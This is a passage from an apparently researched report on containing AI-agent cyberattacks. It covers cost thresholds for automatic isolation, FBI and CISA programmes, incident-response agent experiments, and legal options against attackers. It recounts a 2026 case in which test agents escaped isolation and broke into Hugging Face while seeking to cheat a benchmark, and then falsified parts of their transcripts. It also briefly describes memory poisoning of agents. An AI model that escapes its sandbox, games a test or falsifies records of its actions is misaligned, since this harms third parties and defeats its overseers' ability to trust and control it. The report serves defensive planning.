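Suppose a detector raises an alert, and the operator can either isolate part of its network now or ask a person first. Let p be the probability that the alert is real and q the probability that the attacker succeeds while the person decides. Let L be the loss if the attacker succeeds and C the loss from isolating that part of the network needlessly.

Waiting costs the operator L if the alert is real and the attacker also wins the race, so the expected loss from waiting is p·q·L. Acting at once costs C if the alert is false, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)·C. The operator should act at once if

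p·q·L > (1 − p)·C

The cost of isolating the network during a real attack does not appear, because the person would order the same isolation a little later.

The value of q depends on the speed of both sides. Suppose that half of all attacks succeed within a time m, and that an attack is as likely to succeed in one minute as in the next. The probability that it succeeds within a decision time t is then

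q = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Suppose an alert has a 30% chance of being real, the possible loss is $20 million, and the median attack time is three hours. Isolating an office network needlessly costs $0.5 million, and stopping a plant needlessly costs $10 million. If the person needs an hour, q is about 0.21, and if the person needs five minutes, it is about 0.02.

| Step | Time to decide | Expected loss from waiting | Expected cost of acting at once | Better choice |
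|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the office network | 1 hour | $1.24m | $0.35m | Act at once |
| Isolate the office network | 5 minutes | $0.11m | $0.35m | Wait for the person |
| Stop the plant | 1 hour | $1.24m | $7m | Wait for the person |
| Stop the plant | 5 minutes | $0.11m | $7m | Wait for the person |

For the office network, the two choices cost the same when the decision takes about 16 minutes. An operator that can reliably get an answer sooner should ask first. Paying someone to answer the phone at night may therefore help as much as buying a better detector.

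Under the same rule, the operator should act at once if the probability that the alarm is real is at least C ÷ (C + q·L). For the office network, this threshold is 11% if the decision takes an hour and 57% if it takes five minutes. The single-sign alarm described earlier, which has a 9% chance of being real when one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacking agent, would fall just below the 11% threshold.

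These results depend heavily on the attack's speed. The three-hour median is pessimistic because Microsoft's figure describes the fastest cases. With the 15.4-hour median that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved on the Zero Energy range, the expected loss from a one-hour wait drops to $0.26 million, and the operator should wait even before isolating the office network. The threshold should therefore change when an ISAC or the FBI reports that attackers have become faster.

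The assumption of a constant chance of success matters less. It is unrealistic, because an attacker two hours into an intrusion is usually closer to succeeding than one who has just arrived. Suppose instead that every attack takes exactly three hours and the alarm is equally likely to come at any point. The attacker then succeeds during a one-hour decision a third of the time, so the expected loss from waiting is $2 million, compared with $0.17 million for a five-minute decision. The choices in the table stay the same. But if the operator's alarms usually come late in an attack, q is higher and the case for acting at once is stronger.

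### Tiers of pre-authorised action

An operator can also use the rule in reverse to find the cost above which a step should need someone's approval. The limits below assume the same loss and attack time.

| Evidence | Probability that the alert is real | Limit if a person needs an hour | Limit if a person needs five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign of an agent | 0.1% | $4,100 | $380 |
| The alert in the example | 30% | $1.8m | $160,000 |
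| Two independent signs | 50% | $4.1m | $380,000 |

Software can safely take very cheap steps on weak evidence. Making one user sign in again costs almost nothing, so it is worthwhile even if 999 of 1,000 such alarms are false. Isolating a whole office network on the same evidence would be absurd. The limits also fall by a factor of about eleven when a person can decide in five minutes, so an operator with a good night shift should leave less to software than one without. This suggests three tiers:

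| Who acts | Typical steps | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Software, at once | End a session and require a new sign-in; revoke an exposed key; isolate one office computer | Fixed rules, a cap on the number of machines, and an immediate message to the person on duty |
| A named person on duty, within 15 minutes | Isolate a group of office machines; disable an administrator's account; close a supplier's connection; separate the office network from the industrial control system | Steps that managers have approved and staff have rehearsed; a named deputy |
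| The person in charge of the plant, under its safety rules | Stop pumps, open breakers or halt production | No access for security software |

The plan has to cover what happens if nobody answers. An unanswered call is a sign that the wait will be long, which raises q. After 15 minutes, software could therefore take the middle-tier steps that cost less than the one-hour limit. It should never stop the plant by default, because a sudden shutdown can damage equipment or injure people, and an operator should not trade injuries against dollars in a formula. Plants already have safety systems that stop machinery automatically when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Those systems should keep working as designed, out of reach of both the attacker and the security software.

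*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, by Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), proposes a similar structure from a regulatory perspective. They argue that when software has to act faster than people can approve, people must exercise judgement beforehand. Each operator would write an "autonomy envelope" that lists the actions software may take, the equipment it may never alter, how long an action may last, and the safe state to return to if something fails. In their example of an electricity grid, software may isolate parts of the network and filter traffic, but it may not operate physical switches or change the settings of protection relays, which disconnect faulty equipment.

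Outside the envelope, the software must ask a person or fall back to a more limited mode. Yazdinejad and colleagues would trigger this when an action has lasted too long, when the system's confidence is too low, or when the estimated risk or the effect on outsiders is too high. They leave the exact thresholds to operators and regulators, who could use the cost rule to set them. Their treatment of deception, such as diverting an intruder to a fake server, is unclear because they list it both among the actions that software may take automatically and among those that require a person.

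If an isolation ends automatically after a time limit, an attacker can wait it out. Automatic expiry makes sense for steps that interrupt a service, because the harm from a mistake grows with every hour. But a single office computer can stay isolated until somebody has examined it, and a revoked key should stay revoked.

Blocking outgoing traffic from a compromised server should work particularly well against AI agents. The agents in the ARTEX and GTG-1002 cases relied on models outside the victim's network, so they needed a working connection to keep giving commands. Without one, an agent can no longer see results or adapt. Malware that carries its own instructions could continue, as could an agent that had installed a small model inside the network. Most servers need to contact only a few outside addresses, and an operator that has listed them in advance can block everything else with little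 disruption.

### The FBI's Countershift campaign and CISA's advice

The FBI's Countershift campaign began on 30 November 2026 and runs until 1 March 2027. All 55 FBI field offices are taking part, and organisations of any size can join. Caputo (2026) lists the campaign's six aims in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*: "defend at machine speed", secure machine identities, secure trusted software, secure and use AI, verify who gets access, and "operate through disruption".

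Caputo describes defending at machine speed as using AI to stop very fast break-ins. The FBI's advice, as Constantin reports it, is more about deciding in advance who has the authority to act in an emergency. Leatherman said organisations should settle which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service. These decisions also separate the first two tiers. They are harder than buying an AI defence product, which a company can do quickly and still have nobody with permission to let it disconnect anything.

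Other parts of Countershift make containment less disruptive or more complete. The FBI wants teams to know what each machine identity, meaning a password or key built into software, can reach and how to shut it off. An operator that lacks this knowledge cannot estimate C, because its billing system, for example, may depend on the key it revokes. The FBI also advises organisations to confirm, after a warning, that protection covers every affected system. In one ARTEX intrusion, the agents searched for machines without protective software, so leaving even a few machines unprotected can undo the rest of the containment work.

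CISA published its advice on the same day. It recommends pre-approved containment steps and asks organisations to rehearse responses to four kinds of incident, gHale (2026) reports in *How to Slow Down Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. Each kind calls for a different first step. If attackers exploit an internet-facing system, the operator can isolate it. If they take over an identity, the operator can end its sessions and revoke its credentials. If they abuse the permissions of an application interface, as in the South Korean bank breaches, the operator can restrict that interface and leave everything else running. If they obtain secrets such as keys, the operator has to replace them. Rehearsals let staff find out what else each step will break.

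In *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026), John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, said that very little usually comes of campaigns like Countershift and that they mostly reach people who already agree. He considered the recommendations solid but wanted money for municipalities that cannot afford to carry them out. This criticism is strongest for the middle tier. Software to end suspicious sessions is fairly cheap, but having a person who can answer within 15 minutes at any hour requires several salaries or a contract with an outside firm, and small water utilities can afford neither without outside funding.

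### Running essential services while cut off

Operators can also change the result of the rule by making isolation less disruptive. In July 2026 CISA and its partner agencies in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *CI Fortify*, a guide to isolating the systems behind essential services. Its aim is "the continued operation of critical services in a state of isolation" (quoted in Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*).

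The guide has six steps. An operator first identifies its vital systems, the minimum it needs to keep the critical service going, and then its critical customers. It groups networks and machines by how critical and how trusted they are. It maps every connection to the vital systems and marks where it could cut those connections. It then builds proper separation at those points, and finally writes and tests a plan for using them.

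A water utility that maps its network connections before an attack might find that its pumps can run without the internet, but that staff read the tank levels through a supplier's cloud service. If it cut the connection during an attack, the pumps would keep running and staff wouldn't know when to stop them. The utility could install local displays or send people to read the gauges.

In the example above, a needless shutdown cost $10 million, so the operator had to wait. Suppose that after following the guide, the operator can disconnect the plant from outside networks and keep it running, at a cost of $1 million in extra staff and lost efficiency. With the same detector, the expected cost of acting at once drops from $7 million to $0.7 million. That is less than the $1.24 million expected loss from waiting an hour, so the operator should now act at once.

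Isolation can still hurt people outside the company. Plumb reports that in the week of the guide's release, CAF Bank suspended its online services because of a flaw in another company's software, and the charities it serves could not pay their staff. In the same week, a coordinated attack disrupted the industrial systems of water utilities in Minnesota. A bank's service consists largely of its connections, so a bank can do much less than a water plant while cut off. Banks need narrower steps, such as suspending new payees while letting regular salaries go through.

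Isolation does not remove an attacker who is already inside the vital systems. Staff still have to find and remove malicious software before they reconnect, and they need clean backups that the attackers could not reach. Isolation also cuts the operator off from its suppliers' remote help when it most needs advice. A tested plan should include a way to bring in an engineer, or a separate connection that staff open only for a supervised session.

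### Experiments with AI agents that plan the response

AI agents could help after the first containment step, when responders have to work out what the attackers did and in what order to repair the damage. Gao and colleagues trained a language model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics processor, to plan this work. Each of the model's 50,000 training examples paired incident information with the correct assessment of how far the response had progressed.

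The agent tracks whether the defenders have contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, hardened the systems and restored service. At each step it proposes three actions, simulates three possible continuations of each, and chooses the action with the shortest expected recovery time. It also predicts the next alerts. If the real alerts differ too much from the prediction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generates another explanation of the attack and the agent plans again.

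Gao and colleagues tested the agent on logs from four public collections, which included ransomware, web attacks and multi-stage intrusions. It recovered up to 23% faster than DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, with similar failure rates. The experiment measured recovery time by counting actions rather than minutes. Each action counted as one unit, an action that GPT-5.2 judged superfluous as two, and a failed plan as 20, so disconnecting a cable in a few seconds counted the same as rebuilding a server over a day. The result shows that the agent wrote more economical plans, as judged by GPT-5.2, which had also helped it plan.

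Gao, Chen and Li (2026) ran a second, more realistic experiment in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*. They built an emulated company network with about 33 connected components. Such a copy, called a digital twin, lets the defender run tests without touching the real machines. One agent infers the attack from the alerts, and the system replays that attack in the twin. If the effects do not match the alerts, the agent revises its inference. Other agents then decide which machine to repair first, propose actions and write the commands. The system tests these in the twin before choosing among them.

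The baselines were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and the three attack scenarios became progressively more complex.

| Scenario | Success: new system | Success: best baseline | Planning time: new system | Planning time: baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 minutes | 29 to 34 minutes |
| Experienced | 88% | 67% | 103 minutes | 71 to 83 minutes |
| Expert | 86% | 60% | 107 minutes | 77 to 90 minutes |

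Carrying out the new system's commands took 44 seconds in the novice scenario and under two and a half minutes in the others. The system spent almost all its time planning. Replaying the attack helped considerably in some cases. For one method of gaining administrator rights in the experienced scenario, it raised the share of correct inferences from 15% to 65%. In the novice scenario, the system missed about 40% of the attack's main steps on average, even after the replay.

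The impressive success rates come from tests on an attack that had stopped spreading. In Gao, Chen and Li's mathematical model, a machine that is safe at the start stays safe throughout the recovery, whereas a live agent would keep spreading. If containment had to wait for the complete plan, an attacker that takes a median of three hours would succeed first in 26% to 34% of cases. A recovery also counted as successful if its commands worked in the twin, but a real operator's twin would differ from its network in ways nobody had noticed. Newer models have since overtaken the baselines and might plan faster and better.

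With current planning times, agents like these are best used after a simple rule has isolated the affected machines. A slow plan then prolongs the interruption but doesn't let the attacker take over more machines. An engineer can also read the plan before anything runs, which takes little time compared with the 80 minutes or more the system took to write it.

### Provoked outages and faulty defenders

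Attackers could try to use automatic containment to make an operator cause its own outage. An attacker who knows that two signs of an agent will trigger the isolation of an office network can produce both on purpose, perhaps every night. An operator can also stop an essential service as a precaution, without being tricked. Colonial Pipeline did this in May 2021, when it shut down its fuel pipeline on the American East Coast for about five days after ransomware hit its office computers. Fuel shortages followed.

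The cost rule takes p as given, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can manipulate p. Operators can limit this problem by considering who can produce each signal. Anyone on the internet can cause failed sign-ins or send rapid web requests, so those signals should never be enough to isolate an internal system. Contact with a decoy deep inside the network is harder to fake because the attacker must first get in, which would itself justify isolation. Operators can also cap automatic isolations, for example at three a day, and have a person decide on any further ones. That person may notice that someone is provoking the isolations. The best protection is the ability to keep the service running during isolation, because provoking an isolation then achieves little.

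Automated defenders can also fail when no one is attacking. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including many in hospitals and airports. Human responders rarely make the same mistake on millions of machines within an hour. Operators should therefore introduce new containment rules on a few machines first, and begin with a trial in which the software only records the actions it would have taken. The trial also measures the rate of false alarms, which the operator needs to estimate p.

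*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes several further risks from AI agents that choose their own responses. They include cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others that rely on it, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information an agent keeps for later decisions. A poisoned agent might, for example, treat a stolen account as an approved tester's. The survey's autonomy scale rates agents that plan, act and learn continuously as very high risk and hard to audit. The survey also describes a design by Oesch and others in which each agent handles only one stage of the defence, which limits what a confused or hijacked agent can do.

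A containment system needs the power to disconnect machines throughout the network, so a hijacked one could be worse than none. The operator should let it isolate machines and revoke credentials but not delete files, install programs or change its own rules. Its credentials should be separate from those of ordinary administrators, so that an attacker who takes over an administrator's account does not also gain control of the containment system. Staff need a way to override it by hand that works when the network is down. For industrial control systems, this can be a physical switch that disconnects them from the office network and that no remote attacker can flip back.

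Yazdinejad and colleagues raise the problem of who is responsible for automatic actions. When software isolates a substation and customers lose power, nobody has approved that action at the time, and the blame may be spread among the designer, the vendor and the operator. The researchers propose keeping protected logs and recording the version of the model and rules in force, so that an outside auditor can trace each action back through the system's assessment to the original event. Records alone do not settle who answers for the decision. An operator can settle this internally by having a named executive sign the list of automatic steps and review it after every use, although a court might still divide liability differently.

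Automatic steps can also harm a neighbouring operator. Electricity grids connect across company and national borders, so isolating part of one can disturb another before anyone has time to call. Yazdinejad and colleagues would require a person to approve actions that affect another organisation's systems, and would have neighbouring operators agree in advance on how to notify one another. Under the cost rule, C includes the neighbour's losses, because an operator that counts only its own will disconnect too readily. The operator can know those losses only if it has discussed them with the neighbour beforehand.

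## Cutting off the attacking agents outside the victim's network

An operator that contains an intrusion protects its own network, but the attackers can carry on elsewhere. Vapor Panda, for instance, had more than 200 targets. Stopping a whole campaign requires taking away the model, computers, network addresses, credentials and money that the agents depend on. The operator under attack usually controls only its own credentials, so it has to ask other companies or the government to withdraw the rest.

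### What each company can withdraw

An AI provider can stop an agent that uses its model by closing the attacker's account. The victim sends the provider the times of the attack, the internet addresses involved and samples of the agent's commands, and the provider looks for matching requests in its records. The provider needs no court order, because its terms of use forbid hacking and allow it to suspend customers. Finding the account can take much longer than the few minutes needed to close it. Anthropic spent ten days mapping GTG-1002's activity, though it banned accounts during that time. The request fails if the victim asks the wrong provider, and early in an attack the victim may not know which model the agents are using.

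Sometimes the account used in an attack belongs to another victim. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to reach its AI services, and a court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In such cases the provider should revoke the stolen key and leave the customer's account open.

A cloud provider can use its own terms of service to suspend a machine that attackers have rented. It should first copy the machine's memory and disk, which may hold the only record of what the agents did. American police generally need a warrant to obtain the copy, though the law lets a provider hand over data voluntarily in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. An attack on a hospital might qualify, but the theft of bank records probably would not.

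As a rough guide, a cooperative provider with night staff could suspend the machine within hours. A warrant may take days, and a formal request to a foreign government can take months. Countries in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime keep contact points available around the clock to help preserve data abroad, but preserving data doesn't stop an attack.

Network addresses and domain names are harder to withdraw without hurting bystanders. An internet provider can block an address, and a court can order a registry to redirect a domain, usually after days of preparation. These measures work poorly when agents communicate through ordinary public websites, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in described below. Seizing those sites would have cut off all their other users. The sites' owners could only remove particular accounts and files.

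Credentials are the quickest to withdraw. Whoever issued a password or key can revoke it at once without anyone else's permission, and this works whatever model the agents use. Revocation fails if responders overlook a stolen credential. It also fails if the attackers have copied the signing key that a system uses to issue credentials, so responders have to replace that key too.

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze the attackers' money. The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 describes a team that works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers and helps return hundreds of millions of dollars to victims each year. Another unit traces and seizes cryptocurrency. These measures reduce losses and make the next campaign harder to fund, but they will rarely stop an attack in progress because agents need very little money, as the Zero Energy tests showed.

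Any company that receives such a request has to check who sent it. Criminals have posed as police officers to obtain customer data from technology companies, and an attacker could use the same trick to get a defender's account closed during an incident. Operators should therefore agree in advance with their cloud and AI providers on contacts and a way to verify them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

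Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part.

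No person directed the attack. OpenAI owned the model and the computers it ran on, so it could stop the agents without asking a court or another company. The case shows how long a cut-off can take even in the easiest circumstances. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own report by the technology company noze.

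| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software server, and rebuilds it. Cyber tests resume on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt server. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts their network access. Their last recorded action is at 14:14 on 13 July. |
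| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials and find that they are probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocks the tests and cuts off outbound traffic. |
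| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' involvement. |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved. |

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems without knowing which model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI triage system that linked separate warning signs. But according to noze's summary of the company's later report, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, and nobody had given them enough priority or put them together in time. About 58 hours, mostly over a weekend, passed between the first leak of secrets from Hugging Face's servers and the agents' last recorded action. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

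Safeguards on commercial AI models then slowed the investigation. Hugging Face wanted a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. Other operators should arrange access to such a programme, or prepare a local model, before they need it. A local model also keeps the stolen passwords in the logs within the company.

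OpenAI began stopping the tests six days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion, although OpenAI staff had seen related activity in June. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI (2026) gave a more flattering account on 21 July, writing that its own security team had discovered the activity. The team did detect the agents inside OpenAI's network on 19 July, but Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard of the attack. The dates in OpenAI's technical report are consistent with their account.

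The companies may have missed a chance on 17 July to link the attack to OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July contained no server names or other indicators that outsiders could have searched for. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had already found the name by 17 July and mentioned it then, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the agents attacked OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

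After the alert, OpenAI took 5 hours 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. In that time the agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys and took full control of a machine. If an AI provider took as long to stop an agent that was attacking an operator, 72% of attacks with a median time to success of three hours would succeed first, as would 22% of those with a median of 15.4 hours. These figures use the constant chance of success assumed earlier. The operator therefore has to contain the attack without waiting for the provider, whose action mainly protects the attackers' next targets.

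Finding every copy of a model takes even longer. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research models, but OpenAI later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. A provider that keeps a current list of every running copy could finish sooner.

### The government's role and the investigations

In the public accounts, the government played little part in stopping the attack. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, but the companies made the connection themselves. After OpenAI's announcement, a White House official said Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

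Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI in August, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and California sued the company in November. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

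Independent investigators have examined how the agents behaved but not how OpenAI responded. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand transcripts and kept the right to redact non-public information. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. By agreement, their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so the only public explanation of why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June comes from the company itself.

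The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Responders should therefore check an agent's transcript against separate network and system logs. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

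OpenAI is now writing rules that define which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recommends that anyone running such tests settle these questions beforehand. The rules resemble an operator's pre-authorised actions. If the test had paused automatically when an agent began scanning networks unexpectedly, the decision on 27 June would not have depended on whoever was on call.

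### How the options change with where the model runs

Most criminals do not run their agents on the model developer's computers. How responders can cut the agents off depends on whether the criminals use a commercial model, run an open-weight model on rented computers, or run one on their own hardware.

| Measure | Commercial model | Open-weight model, rented computers | Open-weight model, attackers' own hardware |
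|---|---|---|---|
| Close the model account | Stops the agent if the provider cooperates | Not available | Not available |
| Suspend rented computers | Stops any tools that run there | Stops the model and usually its tools | Affects only machines rented for other purposes |
| Revoke stolen credentials | Works | Works | Works |
| Block addresses or seize domains | Helps, often briefly | Helps, often briefly | Helps, often briefly |
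| Freeze money | May stop payment for the model | May stop payment for the computers | Affects only the proceeds and later purchases |
| Seize the hardware | Needs the provider's help or a warrant | Needs the cloud company's help or a warrant | Stops the agent if local police cooperate |

A victim usually can't tell at first which column applies. Hugging Face did not know whether its attackers were using an open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards they had defeated. An operator should therefore start by revoking credentials and blocking traffic, which work in every case, and contact the likely providers at the same time.

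Defenders have the most options when the attackers use a commercial model whose provider is willing to help. However, many ARTEX attackers used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company over which American courts have little power. If the attackers run an open-weight model on rented computers, the cloud company is the most useful partner. It can remove the model and the tools in one step, but it normally doesn't monitor what its customers' programs do and may need a victim's report before it acts.

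When the attackers own the hardware, outsiders can stop the model only by gaining access to the machines, through the local police or a government cyber operation. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows that a company can run a capable model itself during an emergency, and a well-equipped criminal group could do the same. Open-weight models are also only months behind the best commercial ones. Closing accounts will still catch attackers who prefer cheap and convenient services, but it will probably become less effective against the most capable groups each year.

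### Who may lawfully act against attackers' computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, generally forbids a victim from breaking into an attacker's computer, even to delete its own stolen data. A company may block traffic, revoke keys and suspend customers because it is acting on its own systems. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

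The FBI normally asks a court for permission before it acts on computers outside the victim's network. Since December 2016, federal rules have allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of computers across the country if hackers have damaged machines in at least five judicial districts. In 2021 the FBI used this power to delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers whose owners had not removed them. It later deleted a Chinese state group's malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers. Such operations can help victims who don't know they have been hacked. But American warrants work best on machines in the United States, and the FBI depends on foreign partners for much of the work on machines elsewhere.

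Takedowns often disrupt attackers only temporarily. In December 2023 the FBI seized websites belonging to the ransomware gang AlphV and gave hundreds of victims a tool to recover their files. Two months later, AlphV's associates attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims for much of the United States, and collected a $22 million ransom.

The FBI wants to respond with more frequent takedowns. Leatherman said that large joint operations happen about half a dozen times a year and that the bureau wants a steadier pace, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Under the September strategy, the partner with the best access or legal authority leads each phase, and operations target the attackers' infrastructure, money and tools together. A task force of more than 30 agencies is supposed to keep operations from interfering with one another. The FBI wants to cut the time between detecting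 a threat and warning its partners from days to minutes. It has no comparable target for disrupting attackers, and even weekly takedowns would be too slow to stop an attack that lasts hours.

The strategy also relies on victims to report attacks quickly. Leatherman said companies had become less willing to share information with the FBI over the past few years, partly because they fear it will reach their regulators. In some cases, outside lawyers hold up the information for weeks while the attackers entrench themselves. An operator can avoid that delay by agreeing in advance with its lawyers on what staff may share during an attack.

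On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that brings private companies into offensive cyber operations. Vetted American contractors will be able to spy on foreign criminal groups' systems and disrupt them under government control, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a national coordination centre will run the programme under two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

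Part of the programme is in a classified annex. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether it succeeds. The memorandum does not permit a company under attack to hack back on its own.

### Wrong targets, bystanders and escalation

The Hugging Face break-in shows how easily a fast counterattack could hit the wrong target. The attackers were an American company's test agents, though on 16 July anyone investigating had good reason to suspect a hostile group. Some of the agents' commands ran in a container that belonged to an uninvolved customer of Modal, a cloud company. A contractor that struck back at the source of those commands could have damaged that customer's systems.

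Supporters of the private programme can reply that contractors will not make such choices. The Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security will approve and closely supervise the operations, and Leatherman denied that industry would "pick targets and go after targets themselves". Government approval should prevent some mistakes, though officials would also have needed several days to identify the attacker in July. Misattribution matters much less when a provider suspends an account, because the provider only needs to know that the account is attacking someone and can restore access within minutes if it is wrong.

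According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the programme covers foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans or US interests, unless they are part of a foreign government or work wholly under its direction. If the intelligence agencies cannot clearly show a government connection, the programme assumes there is none. This rule would speed up approvals, but it makes the most dangerous mistake more likely, which is attacking a group that a foreign government secretly directs. That government may treat the operation as an attack by the United States.

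The failure of ordinary policing is a strong argument for the programme. Many groups work from countries that will not arrest them, and they continue to attack hospitals and water systems. The memorandum also forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Just Security doubts that planners can reliably keep an operation below those thresholds. The thresholds alone would also not prevent lesser harm to bystanders, such as a clinic losing its appointment records because it shares a server with criminals.

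Private operations could also disrupt investigations. If a contractor disables a server that the FBI is secretly watching, the bureau may lose its ability to monitor the next attack. Leatherman told reporters it was too early to predict the programme's effects, and that the Department of Justice was still working out how the new powers apply to companies and law enforcement.

Contractors might eventually use AI agents themselves, since nothing in the memorandum excludes them. Just Security recommends that the government first test such agents on realistic simulated networks, monitor them in real time, keep logs that the agents cannot alter and make sure that operators can shut them down. It also recommends a narrower list of targets for them. It proposes limits on these operations instead of a ban on the grounds that America's adversaries will not wait. The July incident supports these limits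 because OpenAI did not notice for days that its agents had attacked another company. A contractor that lost track of its agents in the same way could damage a foreign network before anyone in the US government knew.

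## Coordinating a national response when many operators are hit

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. The Morris worm slowed or crashed thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of those then connected. Programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it within about a day, but many sites had disconnected for safety and could not receive the fix by email. Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon, so that experts and victims would know whom to call.

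### Who leads in the United States

The United States coordinates its national response under Presidential Policy Directive 41, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, which President Obama signed in July 2016. The directive defines a "significant cyber incident" as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or similar interests. Several related incidents can count as one, so 200 small break-ins may qualify together even if none would alone.

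The directive names three agencies to lead the federal response, while a private victim runs its own. The FBI pursues the attackers, which includes gathering evidence and finding other victims. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims protect their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence handles intelligence through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. In August 2025 that office announced plans to fold the centre's work into other units, so the centre may no longer exist in the same form.

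Officials rate cyber incidents from 0 to 5. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* reserve the top rating, Emergency, for an imminent threat to wide-scale critical services, the stability of the government or American lives. Federal disaster officials number their scale in reverse. In the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes*, a level 5 cyber emergency corresponds to a level 1 disaster, so someone who hears only "level 1" could mistake the most severe emergency for a minor incident.

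The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, explains how agencies put the directive into practice. The steps below come from the directive, its annex and CISA's 2024 draft revision of the plan, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update*.

| Step | Who decides | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Set the severity level | The Cyber Response Group, a White House-led committee of agencies, by consensus; the National Security Council if they disagree | A report of an incident that may be serious |
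| Begin using the national plan | The agencies involved | Level 2 |
| Bring companies together for technical work | CISA, through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) | The number and importance of the organisations involved |
| Form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group | The National Security Council's senior committees, the Cyber Response Group, or any two of its member agencies | A significant incident, meaning level 3 or above; mandatory if it hits operators whose failure could be catastrophic |
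| Open the federal cyber response fund | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A significant incident for which other resources are probably insufficient |

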